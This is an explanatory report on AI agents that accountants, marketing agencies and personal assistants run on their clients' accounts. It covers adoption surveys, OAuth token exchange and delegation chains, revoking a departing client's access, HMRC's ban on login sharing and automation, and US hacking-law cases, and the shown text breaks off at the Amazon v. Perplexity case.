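# AI agents that accountants, agencies and assistants use on their clients' accounts

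## Who is involved when an intermediary puts an agent on a client's account

Accountants, marketing agencies, financial advisers and personal assistants do much of their work in their clients' accounts. A bookkeeper posts entries to a client's ledger and files returns through the client's tax account. An agency spends a client's money through the client's advertising account. Some of these intermediaries now pass part of that work to an AI agent, which is software that plans and carries out steps by itself, such as reading a mailbox or posting a ledger entry. The client may not know that an agent is using the account.

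Five parties take part. The *client* is the person or business that owns the account, and the *intermediary* is the person or firm the client has engaged to work on it. The *agent* is the software the intermediary uses to do that work. An *agent vendor* supplies the agent, or the model behind it, to the intermediary. The *account provider* runs the account, and may be a bank, a tax authority, an email service or an advertising platform. The vendor normally deals only with the intermediary, so the client and the vendor may not know of each other.

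"Vendor" often refers to more than one company. A model developer may license its model to a software company, which builds the bookkeeping product that a firm buys. *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, describes a "many hands problem" in which the model's provider, the system's provider and the firm that deployed the agent may each be partly responsible when it makes an error.

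The word "agent" has two meanings here. In law, an agent is ordinarily a person or firm with authority to act for someone else, so a lawyer would call the bookkeeper the client's agent. Tax authorities use the word in the same way. Tax Adviser's *The ethics of AI* (2026) mentions the "Standards for Agents" of HMRC, the UK tax authority, which are standards for human advisers. In the United States, an "enrolled agent" is a tax practitioner with a federal licence. From here on, "agent" means only the software, and "intermediary" means the person or firm.

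### What an agent does that older software did not

Bookkeepers automated parts of their work long before there were AI agents. Accounting software lets them write bank rules, such as one that files any payment to the electricity company under "utilities". A rule does the same thing every time, and a payment that matches no rule stays in a queue until a person looks at it. Scheduling software similarly shows the free slots in a calendar and books the one the visitor clicks.

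The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in its *Tech Futures* report on agentic AI (2026), puts the difference in the planning. Traditional software typically follows a fixed way of solving a problem, while an agent may generate several ways of reaching a goal and then act on one of them. Developers build such a system by connecting a large language model (a statistical model trained on vast amounts of language) to tools such as databases, a memory and other programs. The ICO expects agents to show four capabilities to some degree:

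- perception, which includes handling documents that nobody prepared for a machine to read;
- planning, such as dividing a task into sub-tasks and checking for errors;
- action, from running code to contacting people or other agents;
- learning and memory, so that corrections and preferences carry over to later work.

Suppose a payment to a builder matches no bank rule. An agent told to finish the client's March bookkeeping might find the builder's invoice, read the description, and work out whether the job was a repair (a cost of this year) or an improvement (whose cost the business may have to spread over several years). It could then post the entry and email the client for a missing receipt. People buy agents because nobody has to write those steps down beforehand, but this also means a similar payment in April may set off different steps. The ICO warns that finding out why an agent did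 something may take an intensive search through its logs, and that agents can inherit the language model's tendency to make up facts and present them confidently.

An AI agent uses the information it finds in a loop of planning and acting to complete a task of several steps, according to *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of the UK's competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications regulators. Many AI assistants also search for live information, but that alone does not make them agents. By this test, a chatbot that drafts an email for the bookkeeper to copy out is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when it can decide that the client needs chasing, write the message and send it.

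The DRCF wrote in March 2026 that organisations were mainly deploying agents under close supervision to handle a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. This describes what organisations had chosen to deploy by then, which may be less than the software can do.

### Three working examples

The main example is a bookkeeping firm of six people with 80 clients, most of them small businesses. The owner buys one agent to work on each client's ledger, bank feed (the transactions that the bank sends to the ledger) and tax account, which makes 240 accounts in total. The agent categorizes transactions, reconciles the ledger with the bank, asks clients for missing receipts and prepares tax returns. The bookkeepers give it tasks and check some of the results.

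The firm is fictional but ordinary. The software company Financial Cents surveyed 486 North American accounting and bookkeeping professionals for *The State of AI in Accounting & Bookkeeping 2026* (2026), and 18% of them worked in firms of six to ten people. Of all the firms, 94% offered bookkeeping and 58% prepared and filed tax returns.

In the second case, a marketing agency manages its clients' accounts on advertising platforms, where advertisers bid against each other for space. The agency's AI agent raises and lowers the bids through the day as results come in. The platform charges each client directly, so the money never passes through the agency.

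The last example doesn't involve a firm. A personal assistant uses their own subscription to connect an agent to their employer's mailbox and calendar, so that the agent can sort messages, answer routine ones and arrange meetings. The employer is the client, even though the two have an employment contract rather than a service agreement. Access to a mailbox is sensitive because it holds other people's confidential information as well as the owner's. As an example of risk, the DRCF says that an agent managing an inbox could inadvertently share confidential emails or credentials (passwords and anything else that proves a right to enter an account).

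| | Bookkeeping firm | Marketing agency | Personal assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client | Each of the 80 businesses | Each advertiser | The employer |
| Intermediary | The six-person firm | The agency | The assistant |
| What the agent does | Posts entries, reconciles, prepares returns | Changes bids | Sorts and answers mail, books meetings |
| Agent vendor | Seller of the bookkeeping agent | Seller of the bidding agent | Company behind the assistant's subscription |
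| Account provider | Ledger company, banks, tax authority | Advertising platform | Email and calendar service |
| Typical first cost of an error | A penalty or a wrong tax bill | An overspent budget | A leaked message |

### What the extra layer changes

Someone who puts an agent on their own mailbox picks the product, accepts its terms, tells it what to do, sees the replies it sends, and is embarrassed if one is wrong. When an intermediary puts an agent on a client's account, these roles are split between different people.

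The client first loses the choice of agent. The client chose a bookkeeper, and the agent came later, under a contract between two other businesses. Often the client doesn't know the agent is there. The Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) found that corporate tax and legal departments mostly want their outside firms to use AI but largely cannot tell whether those firms do. Corporate tax departments are among the best-informed clients, so a café owner with a part-time bookkeeper probably knows less. Tax Adviser also lists clients not knowing that their adviser uses AI among the recurring risks in UK tax practice.

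Financial Cents asked firms already using AI how they handle client data, and only 3% of the answers mentioned client consent, disclosure or wording in the engagement letter. The question was open-ended, so some firms that tell their clients may not have mentioned it.

Sometimes the firm did not choose the tool either. Thomson Reuters' *Actionable insights for tax and audit firm leaders* reports that 35% of professionals in tax and audit firms use AI tools at work that their firm has not authorised. The figure comes from the company's March and April 2026 survey of 1,816 professionals in 62 countries, according to Legaltech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026). It covers all AI tools, so it does not show how many were agents. In the bookkeeping example, though, a junior member of staff might have introduced the software rather than the owner.

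Supervision also moves to the intermediary. The DRCF describes an agentic system as having, where appropriate, an interface through which humans set goals and watch what happens. In the bookkeeping firm, that interface is on the bookkeeper's screen. The client sees a finished ledger and may be unable to tell which entries a person made.

Intermediaries buy agents largely to serve more clients with the same staff, and there is some evidence that this works. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) combined a survey of 277 accountants with transaction data on 79 small and mid-sized firms, supplied by a seller of AI-based accounting software. Accountants who had adopted AI supported 55% more clients a week. Not all of the generative AI software in the study would count as an agent, so the figure is only a rough guide to how agents affect capacity. An intermediary's agent can also affect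 more people with a single error than a person's own agent can. A bookkeeping firm's agent can repeat one misreading of a tax rule in 80 sets of books before anybody opens the first.

Finally, the intermediary instructs the agent, but the client bears the first losses from its errors. If a bookkeeper's agent prepares a tax return incorrectly, the tax authority sends the penalty notice to the client. If an agency's agent bids 50 for a click instead of 5, the platform charges the client's card. The client may be able to recover the money from the agency, but must make a claim and is out of pocket in the meantime. An intermediary can therefore save time by skimping on checks without bearing the initial loss. Professional duties and the fear of losing clients encourage more careful checking, but the strength of these incentives will vary a good deal between a chartered accountant and an assistant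 with a personal subscription.

### How far agents are in use in 2026

The headline figures for AI use in accounting are very high, but most of them don't measure the use of agents. *The State of AI in Accounting 2026* (2026), from Karbon, which sells practice-management software, reports that 98% of firms use AI. Its October 2025 survey had 593 respondents, drawn from people within the company's own reach, and Karbon acknowledges the selection bias. CPA Trendlines' *Accountants Race to Tame AI before AI Outruns the Practice* (2026), a round-up of surveys, says that 88% of accountants use AI in client service. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a letter counts towards figures like these. A March 2026 survey of 1,000 US accountants, covered in Accounting Today's *Tax research AI usage doubles, more considering alternative billing*, found growth in the use of research tools, which answer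 questions and don't need access to a client's account.

The Thomson Reuters Institute surveyed 1,514 professionals in October and November 2025 and defined agentic AI for them as AI that completes multi-step tasks autonomously. Only 15% said their organisation used it, and the figure for tax firms was 14%. By comparison, Beastrom (2026), who heads the company's tax and accounting business, notes that 34% of tax firms were using generative AI across the organisation, up from 21% a year earlier. A further 53% of all respondents said their organisations were planning or considering agentic AI, and 77% expected it to be central to their work by 2030. The 53% and 77% measure intentions and expectations, so reports that combine them with the 15% make agents look far more common than they were.

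The closest data on firms like the one in the main example comes from the Financial Cents survey of July and August 2026. One in five respondents said that agentic AI, described to them as tools that take actions on their own, was already doing meaningful work at their firm, and another 47% expected it to within three years. Agents were more common at firms that used AI more widely. Half of the firms with AI embedded in daily work across much of the firm said agents were already doing meaningful work, compared with 9% of those where a few people used AI now and then.

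20% is probably too high an estimate of the share of firms with an agent working in client accounts. "Meaningful work" could mean almost anything, including internal jobs that don't touch a client's books. Among professionals generally, the Thomson Reuters Institute found that workflow automation and research were the top uses for agentic AI. The ICO has also seen sellers call chatbots "AI agents" when they have no connection to outside tools. More specific answers in the Financial Cents survey suggest limited use. Among respondents at firms using AI, 24% personally used it for bank reconciliation and 9% for preparing tax returns. Of the 92 senior accountants, bookkeepers and other service staff who answered a question about review, just 5% let AI handle routine work with only a spot-check.

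The figure could also be too low. In the same survey, 58% of AI-using firms had switched on AI features inside their ledger software. A feature that categorises transactions and posts them unprompted may well be an agent, even if nobody in the firm calls it one. These data don't allow a precise estimate, but both surveys would be consistent with between a tenth and a fifth of small accounting firms using agents by the summer of 2026.

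 That range is a loose inference, since neither survey asked whether an agent had access to clients' accounts.

The two surveys' figures of 14% and 20% can't be read as growth, because the surveys put different questions to different people, and the Thomson Reuters Institute screened its respondents for familiarity with AI. ICAEW's head of tech policy, Esther Mallowah, said in April 2026 that adoption of agents was rising among organisations including accounting firms, but gave no figure. Written rules have lagged behind the use of AI in general. Only 13% of the AI-using firms in the Financial Cents survey had a formal policy. *AI Use in Accounting Firms Surges 78%* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a different survey, in which 63% of firms using AI had no formal security or usage policy.

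There is even less evidence on marketing agencies and personal assistants, and none of these surveys sampled them. The ICO lists booking meetings around people's available times among current and near-term uses, which fits the assistant, but it describes automated promotional campaigns only as something organisations could do. Much of the recent activity it cites consists of company announcements about model updates, kits for building agents, and an experimental "agentic workspace" still awaiting release. These announcements show what an agency could buy, but are little evidence of how many have bought it. OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* calls for more empirical data on how organisations adopt and use agents across sectors.

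## Passwords, delegate logins and tokens: what the account provider can see

When a bookkeeping firm's agent opens a café's tax account, the tax authority may see only the café, the café and the firm, or the agent as well, depending on how the agent got access. A provider can set separate rules only for parties it can tell apart, so a bank that sees only the café's owner can't block the agent without blocking the owner too.

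*RFC 8693*, a 2020 technical standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two kinds of access. In *impersonation*, the person or AI agent acting for the owner has the owner's rights and looks exactly like the owner to the service. In *delegation*, or *delegated access*, they keep a separate identity, and the service knows that they are acting for the owner. Neither term specifies how much they may do. An impersonator's access can be narrow and brief, as Jones and colleagues point out, and a delegate's can be very wide.

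### Four ways into an account

The simplest arrangement is for the café's owner to tell the bookkeeper the password, which the bookkeeper types into the agent's settings. To the account provider, everything the agent does then looks like the owner's activity. A sign-in from an unfamiliar computer may trigger a warning, but the warning doesn't identify who signed in. The owner can't limit the agent's access, so it can do whatever the owner can, which on many services includes changing the password. To end the access, the owner has to change the password and give the new one to everybody else who used the old one. Giving agents personal and work passwords has quickly become common, according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

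A delegate login is better than a shared password. Many email services let the owner of a mailbox name a delegate, who opens it from their own login, so a personal assistant never needs the employer's password. The service can tell the two people apart, and the employer can remove the assistant in the settings without changing anything else. Permissions are usually coarse, so a delegate can typically read the whole mailbox and send from it, but can't change the password. In Microsoft's Exchange, permission to "send on behalf" shows recipients both names, while permission to "send as" shows only the owner's, though the service can identify the sender either way.

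Advertising platforms offer agencies a similar arrangement called a manager account. The agency has its own account, and each advertiser accepts a link to it. Agency staff sign in as themselves and move between the advertisers' accounts, with a level of access such as read-only or editing. Either side can remove the link without affecting the agency's other advertisers. But permission to edit generally covers any change to any campaign, by any amount, so a cap on the agent's spending has to be set elsewhere, such as in the campaign's budget.

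With a professional login, the provider has also registered the intermediary as a business. HMRC, for example, gives accountants their own accounts, and each client authorises the firm for particular taxes, such as VAT but not income tax. HMRC can see which firm is doing the work and for which client. A client can later withdraw authorisation without affecting the firm's other clients. Tax authorities also have rules on who or what may use these logins.

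The strongest of the four is a token with a limited scope. The provider issues this digital pass to the agent's software, so the software doesn't need anyone's password. The scope lists the actions and data the token allows, such as reading bank transactions, and the token normally expires after a set time. The provider can see who authorized the token and which software is using it. The account owner can cancel it without changing any passwords.

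An API key, a fixed string that one program uses to call another, can also let software into an account. It gives broad access without a scope, and anyone who gets hold of it can use it, as NIST warns. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having identities of their own.

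An agent that operates a web browser can undo much of this. Because it clicks and types as a person would, it bypasses the controls that providers attach to tokens and is hard for a provider to tell from the user, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards. Suppose an agency has set up its manager account properly, but the agent works in an employee's open browser window. The platform can see that the agency is acting for the advertiser, which is delegated access. It can't see that software is changing the bids instead of the employee, so the agent is impersonating the employee. Web Bot Auth, a remedy under discussion, would have browsing agents sign their requests cryptographically. The platform could then see whose software was visiting, but not which client it was working for.

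### How an OAuth authorisation works

Most tokens of this kind come from OAuth, a standard that lets software use an account with a person's permission. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, publishes it. To connect the bookkeeping agent to a client's ledger, the usual steps are these:

1. The bookkeeper chooses "connect ledger" in the agent vendor's product. The product sends a browser to the ledger company's site, along with its own identifier and the scopes it wants.
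2. The ledger company asks the person at the browser to sign in. The password goes only to the ledger company.
3. A consent screen shows the product's name and the scopes, perhaps reading bank transactions and posting entries. The person agrees or refuses.
4. If the person agrees, the ledger company sends the browser back to the product with a one-time code.
5. The product sends that code directly to the ledger company, with proof that it is the same software that began the request. In return it gets an access token, and often a refresh token, which it can later trade for new access tokens without asking anyone again.
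6. The agent attaches the access token to each request. The ledger company checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers what the agent is trying to do.

(OAuth's own documents call the product "the client". Here the client is still the café, and the product is the application.)

Who signs in at step 2 determines what the ledger company can see and which accounts the token covers. If the café's owner signs in, the token represents the owner and covers the café's ledger. The ledger company can identify the owner and the application, but not the bookkeeping firm. If the bookkeeper signs in with the firm's login, the ledger company can identify the firm, but the token may cover every client that the login can reach. Some providers ask which client to connect and issue a separate token for each, while others issue one token for all 80 clients.

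### Token exchange, and who counts in a nested token

Token exchange, the addition to OAuth that Jones and colleagues define in RFC 8693, can put the missing parties into the token. Suppose the bookkeeping agent uses a second agent to match receipts to payments. The software requests a new token from the ledger company's *authorisation server*, the system that issues tokens. The request must include a *subject token*, which shows on whose behalf it is made. It can also include an *actor token*, which shows who will do the work. The software can name the service where it will use the new token and request a smaller scope.

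The server checks what it has received, applies its own rules and may then issue a token that identifies both parties. The "sub" field (for subject) names the party the work is done for, and the "act" field (for actor) names the party doing it. Without an actor token, the software can get only an impersonation token, which has the café in "sub" and nobody in "act".

When one actor passes work to another, the server can place the earlier "act" field inside the later one. After the firm has handed the café's books to its agent, and the agent has handed the receipts to a second agent, the contents of the token could look like this:

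```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.ledger.example",
  "aud": "https://api.ledger.example",
  "exp": 1796432400,
  "scope": "transactions.read",
  "sub": "cafe",
  "act": {
    "sub": "receipt-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "bookkeeping-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "bookkeeping-firm"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first four lines give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the expiry time (in seconds since the start of 1970) and the scope. The "act" fields list the most recent actor first. The receipt agent is acting now, the bookkeeping agent gave it the work, and the firm acted first.

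The token names all four parties, but Jones and colleagues let the ledger use only the top-level fields and the current actor to decide whether to allow a request. The ledger can check that the receipt agent may read transactions for the café. It can't refuse a request because the bookkeeping agent is untrusted, or allow one because the firm is trusted, since earlier actors are listed for information only.

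This is awkward for the café, which chose the firm and has probably never heard of the receipt agent, because only the agent's name counts towards access. A provider that wants to respect the café's choice has to do so earlier, when its authorisation server decides whether to issue the token. Another field, "may_act", can help by naming a party that is allowed to act for the token's subject, so the server can refuse requests from anyone else.

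### Why the layers strain these standards

OAuth works best when one person approves one application at a single moment. South describes OAuth's original purpose as letting software act for one human with some of that human's permissions, a description that doesn't fit the bookkeeping firm well.

The person who agrees may not be the account's owner. The *consent chain* is the series of permissions that runs from the café through the firm to the agent and any further service it calls. A consent screen covers only one of these permissions. If the bookkeeper clicks "allow", the ledger company learns that the bookkeeper approved the application, but not whether the café agreed to have an agent in its books.

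An agent may not know which tool or record it needs until it has seen some results (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*), so the firm must either ask for a wide scope at the start or come back for more. A token's contents also don't change after the server issues it, which *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes as a basic mismatch with agents. If the café tells the firm in May to keep out of the payroll, a token issued in April may still cover payroll until it expires or somebody cancels it.

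Asking for permission each time isn't practical for most of the work. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will win the most clicks. That instruction could set off hundreds of changes in a few seconds. People who face too many requests start approving them without reading them, which South and NIST both call consent fatigue. South proposes agreeing limits beforehand, such as a maximum budget, and having the provider's systems enforce them.

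Separate approval still makes sense for rare and serious steps. An OpenID standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets software send a request to the owner's phone and continue other work until the owner answers. Otsuka and colleagues object that this can't keep up with the pace of agents. They are right about ledger entries, but their objection is weaker for tax returns. If all 80 clients file quarterly, the firm's agent would send 320 requests a year, but each client would get only one every three months.

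The number of organisations involved is another difficulty. South finds that present standards work well when a company's agent uses that company's own tools, because a single system identifies every user and sets every permission. The bookkeeping agent, however, deals with a ledger company, several banks and a tax authority, each with its own sign-in system. A financial adviser's agent has the same problem when it collects data from a client's bank, investment platform and credit agency. These organisations cannot rely on one another to confirm who the client is or what the client allowed unless they have agreed on a way to share that information.

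### What the new proposals would add

According to Otsuka and colleagues, services had no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several handovers as of April 2026. They judged that OAuth handles a single handover well. Most of the newer work tries to extend OAuth.

South wants *on-behalf-of* flows to replace impersonation, so that every token an agent uses identifies both the user and the agent. RFC 8693 already has the fields for this, but it leaves many choices to each provider. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing specifications represent actors inconsistently across token types. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes putting the agent in "act" and the party it works for in "sub" in transaction tokens, which carry a request's details between internal services.

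*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for preserving and checking the whole chain of actors. Some of its six versions disclose only part of the chain. A firm might want one of these if it would rather not tell a ledger company which subcontractors it uses, though its clients might prefer full disclosure.

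A list of names also leaves out what each party was allowed to do. The nested token above shows that the bookkeeping agent passed work to the receipt agent, but not what limits the firm had set for the bookkeeping agent. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record for each handover to fill that gap. The paper also notes that the authorisation server writes the "act" field without cryptographic confirmation from the agent that handed over the work.

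Those limits should get tighter along the chain. If the café allows reading and posting, the bookkeeping agent might hold both permissions and give the receipt agent only reading. South describes two ways to do this *narrowing of scope*. With token exchange, the agent asks the authorisation server for a smaller token at every handover, which takes time but keeps control in one place. Token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits let the holder add restrictions without contacting the server. This is quicker, but the server may not know about every copy it later needs to cancel. Ibrahim and Li would rely less on what the token contains and check the current state of every delegation when a request arrives. They support this with proofs and speed tests on large artificial data sets, not tests on a working tax account.

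Scopes can also be narrower. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets software request access to something as specific as one client's transactions for one month, if the provider supports it.

A cruder option would be to cap the length of the chain. RFC 8693 sets no maximum, so "act" fields can nest as deeply as a server permits, but a ledger company could refuse any token with more than two actors. South instead suggests capping the number of operations a credential can perform, which would limit the damage even if nobody cancelled the credential in time.

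Cancelling access along a whole chain of delegations is largely unsolved, according to South. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one service notify others that access has ended, but only if both sides have adopted it. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a research system that treats delegations as a network of links. It can cut one link and leave a shared agent available as long as another valid path leads to it.

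| Proposal or standard | What it offers | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth 2.0 | One person gives one application limited access | In wide use |
| Token exchange | "sub" and "act" fields, smaller tokens | Published; providers choose whether to support it |
| CIBA | Approval on the owner's phone, later on | Published; optional |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Finer permissions than ordinary scopes | Published; optional |
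| Shared Signals Framework | Notice to other services that access has ended | Published; works only between participants |
| McGuinness; Raut | Consistent ways to identify the agent | Individual drafts; these versions expired in November |
| Liu and colleagues; Prasad and colleagues | Limits at each handover; checkable chains | Individual drafts; these versions expire in December |
| Ibrahim and Li; VERA | Live checks on delegations; cutting single links | Research papers |

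Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. Several of these drafts may never become standards.

NIST's work is at an even earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how to handle "on behalf of" delegation and how to connect an agent's identity to a human's. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference session, reported more than 600 formal responses and still described NIST's demonstration project as planned.

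The project will begin with companies that run agents on systems they control and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. A bookkeeping firm's agent is external to a tax authority, so the first guidance may help the firm more with its own computers than with its clients' accounts.

### When one client leaves

Suppose the café moves to another accountant. The old firm's agent works on the café's ledger, bank feed and tax account, so three of the firm's 240 connections must end and the other 237 must keep working. How hard this is depends mostly on how the firm set up the connections.

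Ending access is easy if the agent has a separate token for each client and each account. Someone cancels the café's tokens, including the refresh tokens, which the software could otherwise use to get new access. The café will probably keep its ledger and want the bank to go on sending transactions to it, so the firm should end the agent's access to the bank feed but leave the feed itself running.

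If the agent uses one token from the firm's own login for all 80 clients, cancelling it ends the agent's access to the other 79 as well as to the café. The café should instead withdraw its authorisation of the firm, at both the ledger company and the tax authority. That is enough if the provider checks at each request which clients the login can reach. If the list of clients is stored in the token, the old token may still give access to the café's account until it expires, so the firm has to get a new token for the other 79 and cancel the old one.

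Removing the firm's access doesn't always remove the agent's. If the café's owner clicked "allow" on the consent screen, the agent's token depends on the owner's permission and may keep working after the owner deletes the bookkeeper's seat. To disconnect the agent, the owner would have to find it in the ledger's list of connected applications, where it appears under the vendor's product name. An owner who has dealt only with the bookkeeper may not recognize that name. The firm is better placed to tell the owner what to look for, or to disconnect the agent before handing over the books.

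Any second agent's access is harder to cancel. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one, so cancelling the old token need not cancel the new one. Say the receipt agent gets an hour-long token at 9:59 and the café withdraws its authorisation at 10:00. Unless the provider passes the cancellation on or checks the café's authorisation again, the receipt agent can read the ledger until 10:59. A one-minute token would have expired at about 10:00. Jones and colleagues expect that an exchange won't usually produce a refresh token, but they allow it for work that continues when the user is away, as a lot of bookkeeping by agents does. The firm needs to find and cancel any refresh tokens too.

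VERA's method of cutting single links comes closest to what the firm needs, because it would remove the café's link and leave both agents available through the other 79 clients. This works only if the system records a separate path for each client. If it records only that the firm authorised the agent, that authorisation will look just as valid after the café has left. South recommends deleting an agent's identity when an attacker has taken over the agent, but that would be wrong here because it would disconnect every client.

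Zhou and Zhang warn that a second agent can carry on after the first has changed its plan, and that stored results can remain after access to their source has ended. The firm should therefore stop any messages and returns still queued for the café, and deal separately with the copies that it and its vendors already hold. It can then test this by having each agent try to open the café's ledger, which should fail, and another client's, which should still work.

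## When the client agrees but the account provider does not

A café owner can let a bookkeeper's AI agent use the café's tax account, but the tax authority can still keep the agent out. The owner decides who sees the café's figures and who files its returns. However, the authority keeps the account on its own computers, alongside everyone else's, and the owner had to accept the authority's terms to use it. An agent may therefore need permission from both.

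Providers rarely approve agents one at a time. They usually give general permission by publishing a way for software to connect. A provider may refuse permission in its terms of use, in a letter to the vendor, or by blocking the software.

### HMRC's rules on logins and automation

In a policy paper of 27 May, HMRC (2026) bars customers from sharing their sign-in details for any purpose, and bars anyone else from asking for them. Staff can still use their own organisation's account. A client who wants a bookkeeper to deal with HMRC has to authorise the firm through HMRC's official process. The bookkeeper then uses the firm's own login, an Agent Services Account.

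A client who willingly gives their HMRC password to a bookkeeper still breaks HMRC's terms, even if the bookkeeper asked for it and both thought it harmless. HMRC takes the same view of software that asks for HMRC sign-in details on its own page, and it has found a number of such products on the market. HMRC doesn't object to a password saved in the client's own browser, which only helps the client sign in.

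The most important rule for AI agents is HMRC's ban on "automation tools" in Government Gateway, the sign-in system for its online services. HMRC means software designed to simulate a person, including browser automation, scripted sign-in and screen scraping (copying data from web pages made for people to read). HMRC doesn't mention AI in the paper, but an agent that clicks through a website fits the description. The ban also covers software that only reads, and there is no exception for a tax adviser's own account. A bookkeeper with the café's full authorisation may therefore look up its tax record by hand but not have an agent do it in the same browser window.

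HMRC allows software to connect through its APIs (application programming interfaces), which let programs exchange data directly. Where an API needs the user's approval, HMRC gives the software a token, so the ban on sharing passwords doesn't apply.

| How the firm's agent gets the café's tax data | HMRC's position |
| --- | --- |
| The agent signs in with the owner's password | Forbidden |
| The vendor's product collects the password on its own sign-in page | Forbidden, because HMRC counts this as sharing it |
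| A bookkeeper signs in to the firm's account and the agent operates the browser | Forbidden, even if the agent only reads |
| The agent uses an API, with a token where HMRC requires one | Allowed |
| A bookkeeper signs in, downloads a statement and gives it to the agent | Outside the ban on automation, though the firm's other duties still apply |

HMRC may block an account when it detects unsafe access. It acknowledges that this could disrupt tax return filing and put taxpayers at risk of penalties. The café could therefore face penalties because its bookkeeper took a shortcut. If HMRC blocked the firm's Agent Services Account, that could delay returns for all 80 clients. HMRC also considers advisers who share sign-in details to be in breach of its Standard for Agents, and decides case by case whether to act.

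Multi-factor authentication, which requires something like a one-time code as well as a password, is a more practical obstacle. A script that has only the password stops when the site asks for the code. Somebody must then supply a code at each sign-in, or give the software the secret that generates the codes, which defeats the purpose of a second check. With an API, the user can complete the check themselves when approving access, and the software can then keep working with its token.

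### Why advisers have used their clients' logins

HMRC concedes that its APIs have not always offered what advisers needed, which makes its position harder to defend. It writes that established advisers and software companies use many kinds of automation, and that some workarounds emerged because no secure alternative was available.

In spring 2022, the research company Kantar Public surveyed a representative sample of 873 UK tax advisers by telephone for HMRC (Dokal, 2023, *Research with tax agents to explore experiences of HMRC's digital services*). Of these, 58% had logged in to their clients' online accounts at least occasionally, and 41% had never done so. Dokal reads these logins as a sign that HMRC's services for advisers may not have given them enough access to client data.

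That is probably right, but convenience may explain some of it. Three-quarters of the advisers already used both of HMRC's professional accounts. About a third said not seeing the same information as their clients seriously affected their work, far fewer than the 58% who had used a client's account. But 73% thought greater access to client data would help them significantly, and Dokal suggests advisers may have reported fewer problems because they were used to working around them. The survey counted anyone who had logged in, however rarely, so it doesn't show how many had given a client's password to software.

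Filing by software is routine, so the gap seems to be mainly in looking things up. In a 26 March paper on how third-party software should connect to its systems, HMRC (2026) reports that about 90% of digital returns in 2024 to 2025 came through such software. The number of providers grew from around 600 to almost 3,000 over ten years. Their software made more than 5.4 billion API requests in 2024 to 2025, up from 4.1 billion the year before.

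The more information is missing from the APIs, the more time a small firm needs to obey the ban. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent needs one statement per client that only the website provides, and a bookkeeper takes five minutes to sign in and download it. Doing this every quarter for 80 clients would take just under 27 hours a year. If the agent needed the statement every month, it would take 80 hours, or about two working weeks, and the owner would be more tempted to let the agent use the browser.

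HMRC plans an "API Innovation Portal", where software companies can propose new connections and track their requests. It has promised a detailed delivery plan by spring 2027, along with clearer guidance on which access methods it supports. In May it described the ban on automation as its current policy and said it would provide greater clarity later in 2026. A firm should check for newer guidance before it buys an agent that depends on the website. Until HMRC changes the rule, the ban applies even if a firm uses a workaround because there is no API.

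### Whether the client's consent is enough under US law

HMRC relies on its terms and its power to block accounts. In the United States, a provider may also be able to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which carries both criminal penalties and a right to claim damages. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, or who goes beyond the access they have. A provider suing a company that entered its customers' accounts with their consent would have to argue roughly as follows:

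1. The company itself accessed the provider's computers, and did so intentionally.
2. The provider had not authorised the company, or had withdrawn its authorisation.
3. The customers' consent did not make up for the provider's refusal.
4. The provider suffered the $5,000 of loss that the law requires.

The leading case on customers' consent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in 2016. Facebook users voluntarily gave Power, a rival social network, access to their accounts, and Power kept using them after Facebook told it to stop. As Jones Day explains in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even when users have shared their passwords with it, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised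 access. The judges compared Power to someone who has a friend's key and permission to open the friend's safe deposit box, but whom the bank can still throw out for bringing a shotgun.

The argument against this result is that the account holder is entitled to enter and has invited the helper in. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* compares this to a gate, which nobody has to get around if the account holder opens it. The safe deposit box example shows the weakness in this argument, because the friend owns the jewellery but the bank has to consider the building and its other customers.

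### Amazon v. Perplexity

Ten years later the same court had to decide whether this reasoning applied to an AI agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which has an assistant that can shop for the user. *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) describes how the assistant works. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's browser carries out those instructions and is the only part of the system that communicates with Amazon.

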